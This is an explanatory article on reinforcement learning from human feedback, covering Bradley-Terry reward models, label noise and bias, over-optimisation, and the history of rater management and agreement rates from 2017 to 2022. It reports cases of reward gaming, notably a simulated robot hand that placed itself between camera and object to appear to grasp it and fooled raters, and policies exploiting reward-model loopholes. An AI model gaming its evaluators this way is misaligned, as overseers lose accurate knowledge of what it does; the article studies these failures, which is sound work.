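# From human raters to automated judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback: cost, variability and fidelity

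## How a comparison between two answers becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and mainly for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, there is no rule for what makes a summary good, but most people who read two summaries of the same article can pick the one they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on such choices, and researchers soon applied the method to text.

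At first, people made the judgments. Since 2022, language models have made a growing share of them, and the same procedure with a model's judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A *judge* can be a person or a model. A *rater* is a human judge, usually a paid one, also called a labeler, annotator or contractor in papers. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers.

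### From two answers to a trained model

The procedure starts from a language model that can already answer questions. A model trained only on web text simply continues the text it is given. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may produce further questions about Germany and Italy. Developers correct this by training the model on good example answers. An appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow.

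1. The developer gives the model a prompt and samples two answers. The model chooses its words partly by chance, so the answers usually differ.
2. A judge picks the better answer. The record of that choice is a *preference label*.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, on many such labels, so that it can give any answer a numerical score.
4. The developer trains the original model further, so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The model in training at this step is the *policy*.

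Step 3 reduces the number of human judgments needed. Policy training requires a score for every answer the policy generates, far more than anyone could afford to have raters judge, so a reward model learns from a limited set of labels and scores the answers instead. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose recipe became standard, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy. Leading models now go through many rounds of training and mix in other methods.

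### From labels to scores

A label records only which answer won. To turn wins into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

An answer with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons in four. It is more convenient to work with a score r that can take any value, positive or negative, and to set p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

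P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ, the logistic or sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer. A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 3 points 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only gaps count. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

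Nathan Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training rule from this formula. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of a next word. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all labels, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the judge chose, y⁻ the answer the judge rejected, r the reward model's score, and log the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.11 if the chosen answer scores 2.20 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.30 if the rejected answer scores 2.20 points higher. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, with the largest adjustments where the rejected answer had scored higher.

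*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal error to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two errors is a fresh random draw from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that is centred on zero and the same for every pair. This last assumption rules out any error that depends on what the answers look like. It also implies that judges almost never get an obvious case wrong. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their own raters, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however far apart the two answers are in value.

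Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are sparse. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate a separate score for each answer. The reward model can score answers only because it takes their text as input and applies what it learned from other answers with similar features.

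### Training the policy, and the penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E[r(x, y)] is the average score when x is a prompt from the training set and y an answer that the policy writes. The symbol π stands for the policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer, and π₀ for the frozen starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted. For each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under π and the probability under π₀, then average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The developer sets β, the price of drift: a large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer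 to chase score. (Lee and colleagues write the objective with a weight of 1 − β on the reward, which comes to the same thing after rescaling.)

Training needs to penalize drift because the reward model has seen only a small part of all possible text. Without a penalty, according to Lee and colleagues, the policy can produce text that scores highly but reads badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms.

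The optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 2.20, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about nine times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 81 times as often at β = 0.5. The policy therefore depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on which is higher.

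### Cost, variability and fidelity

Human and automated judges can be compared on three measures. *Cost* is the money and time each judgment takes. *Variability* is how much judgments of the same pair of answers differ, either between judges or when one judge repeats the comparison. Researchers usually report it as an *agreement rate*, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same answer. Two judges choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time. *Fidelity* is how closely the labels, the reward model and the trained policy match what people would want on reflection. It is by far the hardest to measure because there is no record of people's considered opinions to check the labels against.

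Labels can vary little and still have low fidelity, because they can share a *bias*, an error that runs in the same direction across labels and does not cancel as more are collected. *Noise* is error that varies from label to label, so it tends to cancel when there are many labels.

Suppose people would, on reflection, choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score gap is the log-odds of that figure, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Now let 20% of labels flip at random, because raters misread a line or click the wrong button. A collects a label when the judge favours A and the label stands, or when the judge favours B and the label flips:

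0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The log-odds fall to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half the true gap, but A is still ahead. Flipping a share e of the labels multiplies every preference rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive for any flip rate below 50%, so the gap between two answers shrinks but their order stays the same.

Noise increases the number of labels needed to identify the right answer. A single label is now wrong 26% of the time, up from 10%. The majority of five labels is wrong 11% of the time. With a hundred labels, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points, while the right answer's expected share is 24 points above an even split. Noise also shrinks the score gaps, so the same β holds the policy closer to its starting point. In the example above with β = 1, the ratio drops from nine to one to slightly under three to one. A developer can compensate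 by lowering β.

Bias can reverse the order of two answers where random error at the same rate would not. Suppose people on reflection would choose a short answer A over a long answer B 60% of the time. If the judge skims 20% of comparisons and picks the longer answer, but judges the rest properly, A's expected share of the labels is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is less than half. Random flips at the same rate would leave A ahead, at 56%. Collecting more labels makes the wrong result more certain. With 100 labels, the sampling error is 5 points and either answer could come out ahead. With 10,000, it is half a point, and B will almost certainly come out ahead. Even if people would choose A 90% of the time, the order would reverse once the judge went by length in more than about 44% of comparisons.

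The Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for a judge's preference for longer answers, so the reward model treats length as part of quality. Because length helps to predict the label across thousands of unrelated pairs, longer answers generally get higher scores, and the policy gradually learns to produce them.

Agreement rates drop when judges make random errors, but not when they share a bias. Two independent judges who each choose A 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons. Randomly flipping 20% of each judge's choices lowers this to 62%. But two judges who always pick the longer answer agree on every comparison.

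A simulation supports the milder view of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of people to label 300,000 comparisons. They then redrew the labels with Bradley-Terry noise, so that 33.6% differed from the clean version. The best achievable quality still grew with the number of comparisons along the same kind of curve, although the curve fit slightly less well. However, this kind of noise mostly affects near-ties, where a wrong label does the least damage.

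### Where fidelity is lost

There are three conversions between what people would want on reflection and what the policy does: from considered view to label, from label to reward model, and from reward model to policy.

A label can differ from the judge's considered view because the judge was hasty or lacked the knowledge to spot an error. Labels also lose information. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of five or eight steps, but commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training. There may also be no single view to report. Lambert collects the classic doubts: preferences shift with time and context, the strength of different people's preferences can't be measured in a common unit, and Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can combine several people's rankings while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Giving each answer one score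 hides these problems. Paid raters may also have different preferences from the model's eventual users.

A reward model can fail to reproduce even perfect labels if there are too few of them or the model is too small to capture the pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that their reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

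*Over-optimisation* occurs in the last conversion, from reward model to policy, when training keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that this differs from ordinary overfitting because the policy really does get better at earning the score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which rose and then fell. When they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score followed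 R = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the drift penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also show that if the proxy's errors were only well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would have kept rising, just more slowly than the proxy's. Since it fell, either the proxy had some other flaw or its noise was less well-behaved than that.

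The gold model in that experiment was a perfect judge by construction, with no noise or bias relative to the standard the researchers measured against, yet the policy still went wrong. Replacing a rater with an AI judge therefore acts directly on only one of the three conversions, the one from considered view to label. It can help with the others indirectly if cheaper labels lead developers to collect more. In an analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift the developer allows. Once K exceeds what the labels support, further drift risks over-optimisation. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on that gain by only about 40%.

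## 2017 to 2019: why the first systems asked people

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for everything a system does, and for many tasks nobody could write one. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind give the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often rewards behaviour nobody wanted. A person watching the robot can still tell whether it is doing well.

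OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that learned from about 900 human judgments, which a rater gave in under an hour.

People could also have demonstrated tasks for the systems to imitate, or scored everything the systems did while learning. But it is hard to demonstrate how to move a body very unlike one's own, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that imitation alone cannot take a system much beyond the demonstrator's skill. Scoring everything was impractical because the systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. A reward model trained on a small sample of judgments avoided these problems.

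### Automatic scores for text

Language researchers already had automatic metrics they could use as rewards. BLEU, published in 2002 for translation, and ROUGE, published in 2004 for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases a machine's text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. Once the reference exists, scoring another text costs almost nothing. But ROUGE counts only exact matches, so a good paraphrase gets little credit.

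ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well when researchers average its scores over many documents, according to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). But reinforcement learning needs a score that can tell a good summary of an article from a bad summary of the same article, which is harder. The paper compared the metrics with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries, with five ratings for each. ROUGE and BLEU scores correlated with the average rating at only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. About 60% of the summaries that a metric picked out as good were not good by the raters' standard. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations below 0.1 when the output of 13 systems was pooled. Even for ranking whole systems, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation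 Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports that ROUGE's correlation with human judgment is near zero when the systems' scores differ by the small margins common in practice.

Word overlap also misses factual errors. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) mentions wrong names and numbers as examples. Kryściński and colleagues compared 200 machine-written summaries with their source articles and found factual inconsistencies in 60. One summary misidentified a teacher who had tackled a gunman at his school as the gunman.

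These weaknesses matter more once a system trains on the metric. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports that training on ROUGE raised the single-word version of the score from 38.3 to 41.2, while human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of ten. One summary ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on reference summaries brought readability back up to 7.04, so the metric was of some use alongside other training. A milder version of the problem appeared in translation. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), training on a variant of BLEU designed for single sentences raised the BLEU score by 0.81 points and barely changed human ratings, although the gain was small and the raters saw only 500 examples.

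Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the human ratings. The model matched people's judgments significantly better than ROUGE did, and raters gave higher scores to summaries from systems trained on it than to summaries from systems trained on ROUGE.

### Two short clips and a choice

By then Christiano and colleagues had already shown, on simulated robots and Atari video games, that a reward model could learn from comparisons alone. In their system, the policy acted while a program sent a rater pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour and the reward model retrained on the answers so far. The rater could pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the program discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

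The reward model gives a number to each moment of play. A clip's score is the sum of those numbers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two sums into a predicted choice. With the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, the prediction becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05,

which never leaves the range from 5% to 95%. This protects training from slips. Suppose a rater hits the wrong key on a pair whose scores differ by 10 points. Under the plain formula the loss for that label is 10, and training pulls hard on the reward model to accommodate it. Under the adjusted formula the loss is about 3 and the pull is close to nothing.

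To save the raters' time, the team tried to ask only useful questions. They trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on a different random resample of the labels. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues later found no benefit from it.

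The results gave more support to the choice of comparisons over numerical scores. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, reward models learned much more from comparisons than from each clip's true total reward, because rewards varied so widely in size. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

The raters were mostly contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. Before rating, they read a short description of the task, and for Atari they also played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. An experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, which cost about as much as the computing.

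### Raters against a synthetic oracle

The robot tasks and games all came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policy, so they could compare the human raters with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that read the hidden reward and always chose the clip that earned more. This automated judge had no noise, and it had no bias when measured against the hidden reward.

On the eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons by a person brought the policy close to what it achieved with the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On seven Atari games, the team collected 5,500 human labels per game. In most games these did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the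 shortfall: mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

These ratios are rough because training runs of this kind vary a lot, and each human result comes from a single run, while each oracle result is an average of three or five.

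In two tasks, people did better than the oracle. Enduro is a racing game in which a policy that steers at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy learned to pass cars. In Ant, a robot has to move to the right. Raters favoured clips in which it was standing upright, because the researchers' instructions made that the first priority. The original reward function also had a bonus for standing upright, but it worked less well. The better result in Ant was therefore partly due to the written instructions.

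Rewarding intermediate steps can also backfire. When Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine Atari games, using recordings of expert play to start the policy off, human labels beat the oracle only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Raters had favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise. This is an error if the score defines the goal, but someone who wants the character to stay alive might consider the rater's labels more accurate. Comparing raters with the oracle measures how well they reproduce the score, which is only a proxy for what people want.

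A larger test suggests that the timing of the labels matters. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated walker and used the majority's choice. After the first round of labels, the policy trained on human choices did better than the one trained on the oracle's choices on all three tasks. For walking, it earned 87% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned, compared with 69% for the oracle's policy. After the last round, the oracle's policy was ahead, with 91% to 80%. The researchers think people helped early on because they could call a tie between two equally bad attempts, which the oracle never did, but struggled later, when both clips were close to the target.

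### Why labels gathered at the start were not enough

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels before training began. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The labels in this test came from the oracle, so rater error cannot have caused this.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, attribute the failure to early labels covering only what the policy does early on. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no judge has seen, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Its predictions are too high in some of these situations, and training steers the policy towards them. In Pong, an untrained player mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and very few being won.

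A reward model trained on labels from one run may not work for the next. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new policies exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. Gao and colleagues later measured the same over-optimisation in language models. When judges kept labelling the current policy's behaviour during training, the policy still exploited loopholes from time to time, but judges marked these down in the next batch of comparisons, which corrected the reward model.

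Collecting more labels corrects only the faults that raters can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the raters approved. More labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

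### Moving to language

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to four tasks using GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time. Two tasks involved style, with the model continuing a passage of fiction either in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail. The other two were summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts. Workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the judgments.

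Reading the passage takes up much of a rater's time, so each question offered four answers and asked for the best. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to this case:

P(A is best) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))).

One choice then shows that the winner beat three rivals, for a single reading of the passage.

The team first tested the method with a mock judge, much as the Atari researchers had used an oracle. The judge was a small model trained to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, and it always picked the continuation it scored as most positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the judge scored a policy nearly as high as one trained directly on its scores.

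The style tasks needed far fewer labels with real raters. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy tone and 86% for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement, and labels gathered at the start worked as well as labels gathered throughout. In the happy-tone task, raters also preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained on the mock judge 77% of the time. This is an early instance of human labels beating an automated judge on text, but the comparison favored the human labels. The mock judge had been trained on product reviews and was applied to fiction, and the raters who compared the results came from the same workforce that had labeled the winning model's training data.

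A bug in one of these runs reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text that raters marked lowest. The bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time, and the raters could keep marking the text down but had no way to stop the run.

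### How often the judges agreed

The robot tasks and games had a score to check the raters against, but summaries did not, so the researchers measured agreement. Two of them answered a sample of 100 questions that five workers had each answered. Each question had four options, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Who is compared | Happy tone | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
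| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a worker | 44% | 38% |
| Two workers | 38% | 46% |

The main text of the paper gives different figures for authors and workers, 38% for tone and 46% for summaries. These match the appendix's figures for two workers, so they seem to come from the wrong row. The table above uses the appendix's figures because the appendix explains how the team measured each quantity.

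Even people who had designed the task together disagreed on almost 40% of questions. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to the questions, which often required choosing among four summaries with different faults. One might be accurate but leave out the main point, while another might cover everything but get a name wrong.

For happy tone, the three agreement rates fall in the order that noise alone would produce, with careful judges agreeing most with each other and hurried judges least. For summaries, the workers agreed more with each other than with the authors, as would be expected if the workers shared a standard that the authors did not. The evidence is thin, since the margins of error are 2 points for pairs of workers and 5 points for an author and a worker, but what the summarisation models learned also suggests that the workers shared such a standard.

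### The smart copiers

For summaries, the team collected 60,000 four-way comparisons, most while the policy was training. On 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, raters preferred the policy's summary to the one a person had written.

Although the raters disagreed, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the human-written summaries as accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source instead of writing their own, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The paper calls them "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. They usually took the opening words of a news article, but almost never when the article began with an uninformative lead-in. Raters slightly preferred an even simpler method, which was to copy the first three sentences of the text.

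Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise false statements and did not mention copying. The original model sometimes copied sentences, and these were true, so training reinforced copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only supported statements. The counts were 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries, whose errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

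But accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries that were also accurate. The second explanation is that the raters were taking a shortcut. They had to read the source closely to check a paraphrase but could spot a copied sentence at a glance, so raters who wanted to work quickly could choose the summary that copied. OpenAI's announcement presents this explanation much less cautiously than the paper does. Nobody watched the raters work, so the shortcut is an inference, but it accounts for the preference over human-written summaries and fits the agreement figures.

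The way the team collected labels made such a habit hard to catch. Training depended on the labels, so workers had to return them within about half an hour. Scale AI screened its workers with test questions whose answers several trusted workers had agreed on. This would remove careless workers, but not those who used the same shortcut as the trusted workers. By the time the company identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model.

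Collecting more labels did not clearly help either. For Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though results varied too much between training runs to show a trend. The researchers blamed the quality of the data and planned to collect it in batches so they could check each one. They also suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still accept each other's criticisms. The 2020 follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tracked how often raters agreed with the researchers and checked that its models were not just copying.

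## 2020 to 2023: paid labelling teams and how far they agreed

In 2019, OpenAI's summarisation models learned to produce summaries that raters preferred, but the raters' standards differed from the researchers'. The company's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), kept the method but changed how it managed the raters. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. It sent the summaries to raters in large batches between training runs, so raters no longer had to keep up with a policy while it trained.

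### Training and supervising the raters

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements over video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

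The labelling website also made it harder to skim. Before seeing the post, raters had to write down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement. To catch gradual shifts in the raters' standards, most batches also compared summaries from the same baseline model with summaries written by people. The raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

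On comparisons between summaries from a single baseline model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Rater-researcher agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The 2019 questions had four options instead of two, so only the order of the two agreement rates can be compared across the projects, not the percentages. Raters agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other in 2020, but far less often in 2019.

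After discussing a comparison, researchers agreed on it about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from oversights or unsettled criteria, although people may also defer to each other in discussion.

The project also weakened part of the case against the 2019 raters, who had preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a summary written by a person. The new raters had the same preference, so the researchers checked 143 comparisons and found 20 in which a rater scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. These summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable, so some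 of what looked like a shortcut in 2019 may have been a fair judgment of poor reference summaries, at least for news.

### What 72% agreement implies

In the data used for training, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, and that each of two equally good judges finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

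agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 0.72 gives p = 0.83, so two judges can disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons even though each is right about five times out of six.

If three such judges vote, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92.

A researcher who is also right 83% of the time would agree with that majority on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of comparisons. On comparisons that several raters had judged, single raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time, close to the predicted 78%.

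The increase in agreement with the researchers from taking three labels rules out the possibility that everyone agreed on 44% of the comparisons and the rest were pure toss-ups. Two judges would then still agree 72% of the time (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72). But taking three labels would not have raised agreement with the researchers, because a majority vote on a toss-up is still a toss-up.

The independent-error model is only approximate. An appendix reports that raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on the baseline model's summaries. Given this figure and the 73% agreement between researchers, the independent-error model predicts that raters and researchers should agree about 71% of the time, well below the 77% observed. Sampling error could explain part of the gap, and the different pairs of judges may not have seen the same questions.

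These calculations cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. Suppose that on 30% of comparisons, the better summary has a strength that people tend to overlook, so each judge, including each researcher, has an 83% chance of picking the worse summary. On the other 70%, each has an 83% chance of picking the better one, as before. Two judges still agree on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three still agrees with a researcher on 78%, because these rates depend only on how strongly judges favour one summary, whether or not it is the better one. But each judge is now right only 63% of the time, and the majority only 67%.

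OpenAI's checks could not have found such an error either, because they compared raters with researchers. The paper defines its goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". High agreement showed that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, which the raters in the 2019 project had not.

The team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Labels that raters were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than discarding them. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not help either, as one would expect if most of their errors were random.

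### Whether the labels produced better summaries

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better than both, but it also wrote longer summaries. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated that raters preferred its summaries about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before the adjustment.

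The team also compared the reward models with ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the same baseline model, kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model, and asked raters to compare it with the human-written summary. As the number of samples grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than that of the summaries chosen by the reward models. ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on comparisons. On those summaries, the larger reward model still matched raters' preferences 62% of the time, about as often as two raters agreed with each other.

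Training policies hard against an earlier reward model led to over-optimisation, where higher scores predicted worse summaries. The reward model was also more biased towards length than the raters were. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, human judges preferred the edited version 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made it shorter, the figures were 76% for the judges and 66% for the reward model. This bias arose when the reward model was trained on the labels, so better management of raters could not correct it.

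### From summaries to assistants

Answers to general questions are harder to judge than summaries, because no single source text contains everything a rater needs. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to search the web and cite passages to support its answers. Raters judged whether the cited passages supported each claim, instead of researching whether it was true. The researchers expected this to reduce noise in the ratings, but warned that it also encourages a model to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources do not represent the evidence fairly.

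The project employed 56 contractors, 10 from the freelancing platform Upwork and 46 from the labelling company Surge AI. Five of them supplied about half the data. Each contractor completed a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons that every contractor had to do. They surveyed the contractors about whether they had found any shortcuts, the problem suspected in 2019.

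Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to sensitive prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking, but did not apply the cut-off rigidly. Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time so that each reading of a prompt gave more comparisons, with nine answers yielding 36 pairs.

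*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that later released Claude, invited experienced US workers on Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with its models and choose between two replies at each turn. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data at that stage. The researchers judged workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not select them by agreement. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would serve as well as a smaller, more closely checked one.

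The agreement rates from the four projects are as follows. The summary rates cover all the training data, including harder comparisons than those behind the 77% figure.

| Project | Comparisons collected | Two raters | A rater and a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 64,832 | 72% | 73% |
| Nakano and colleagues | about 21,500 | 73% | 74% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | rankings for about 33,000 training prompts | 73% | – |
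| Bai and colleagues | about 162,000 | – | 63% |

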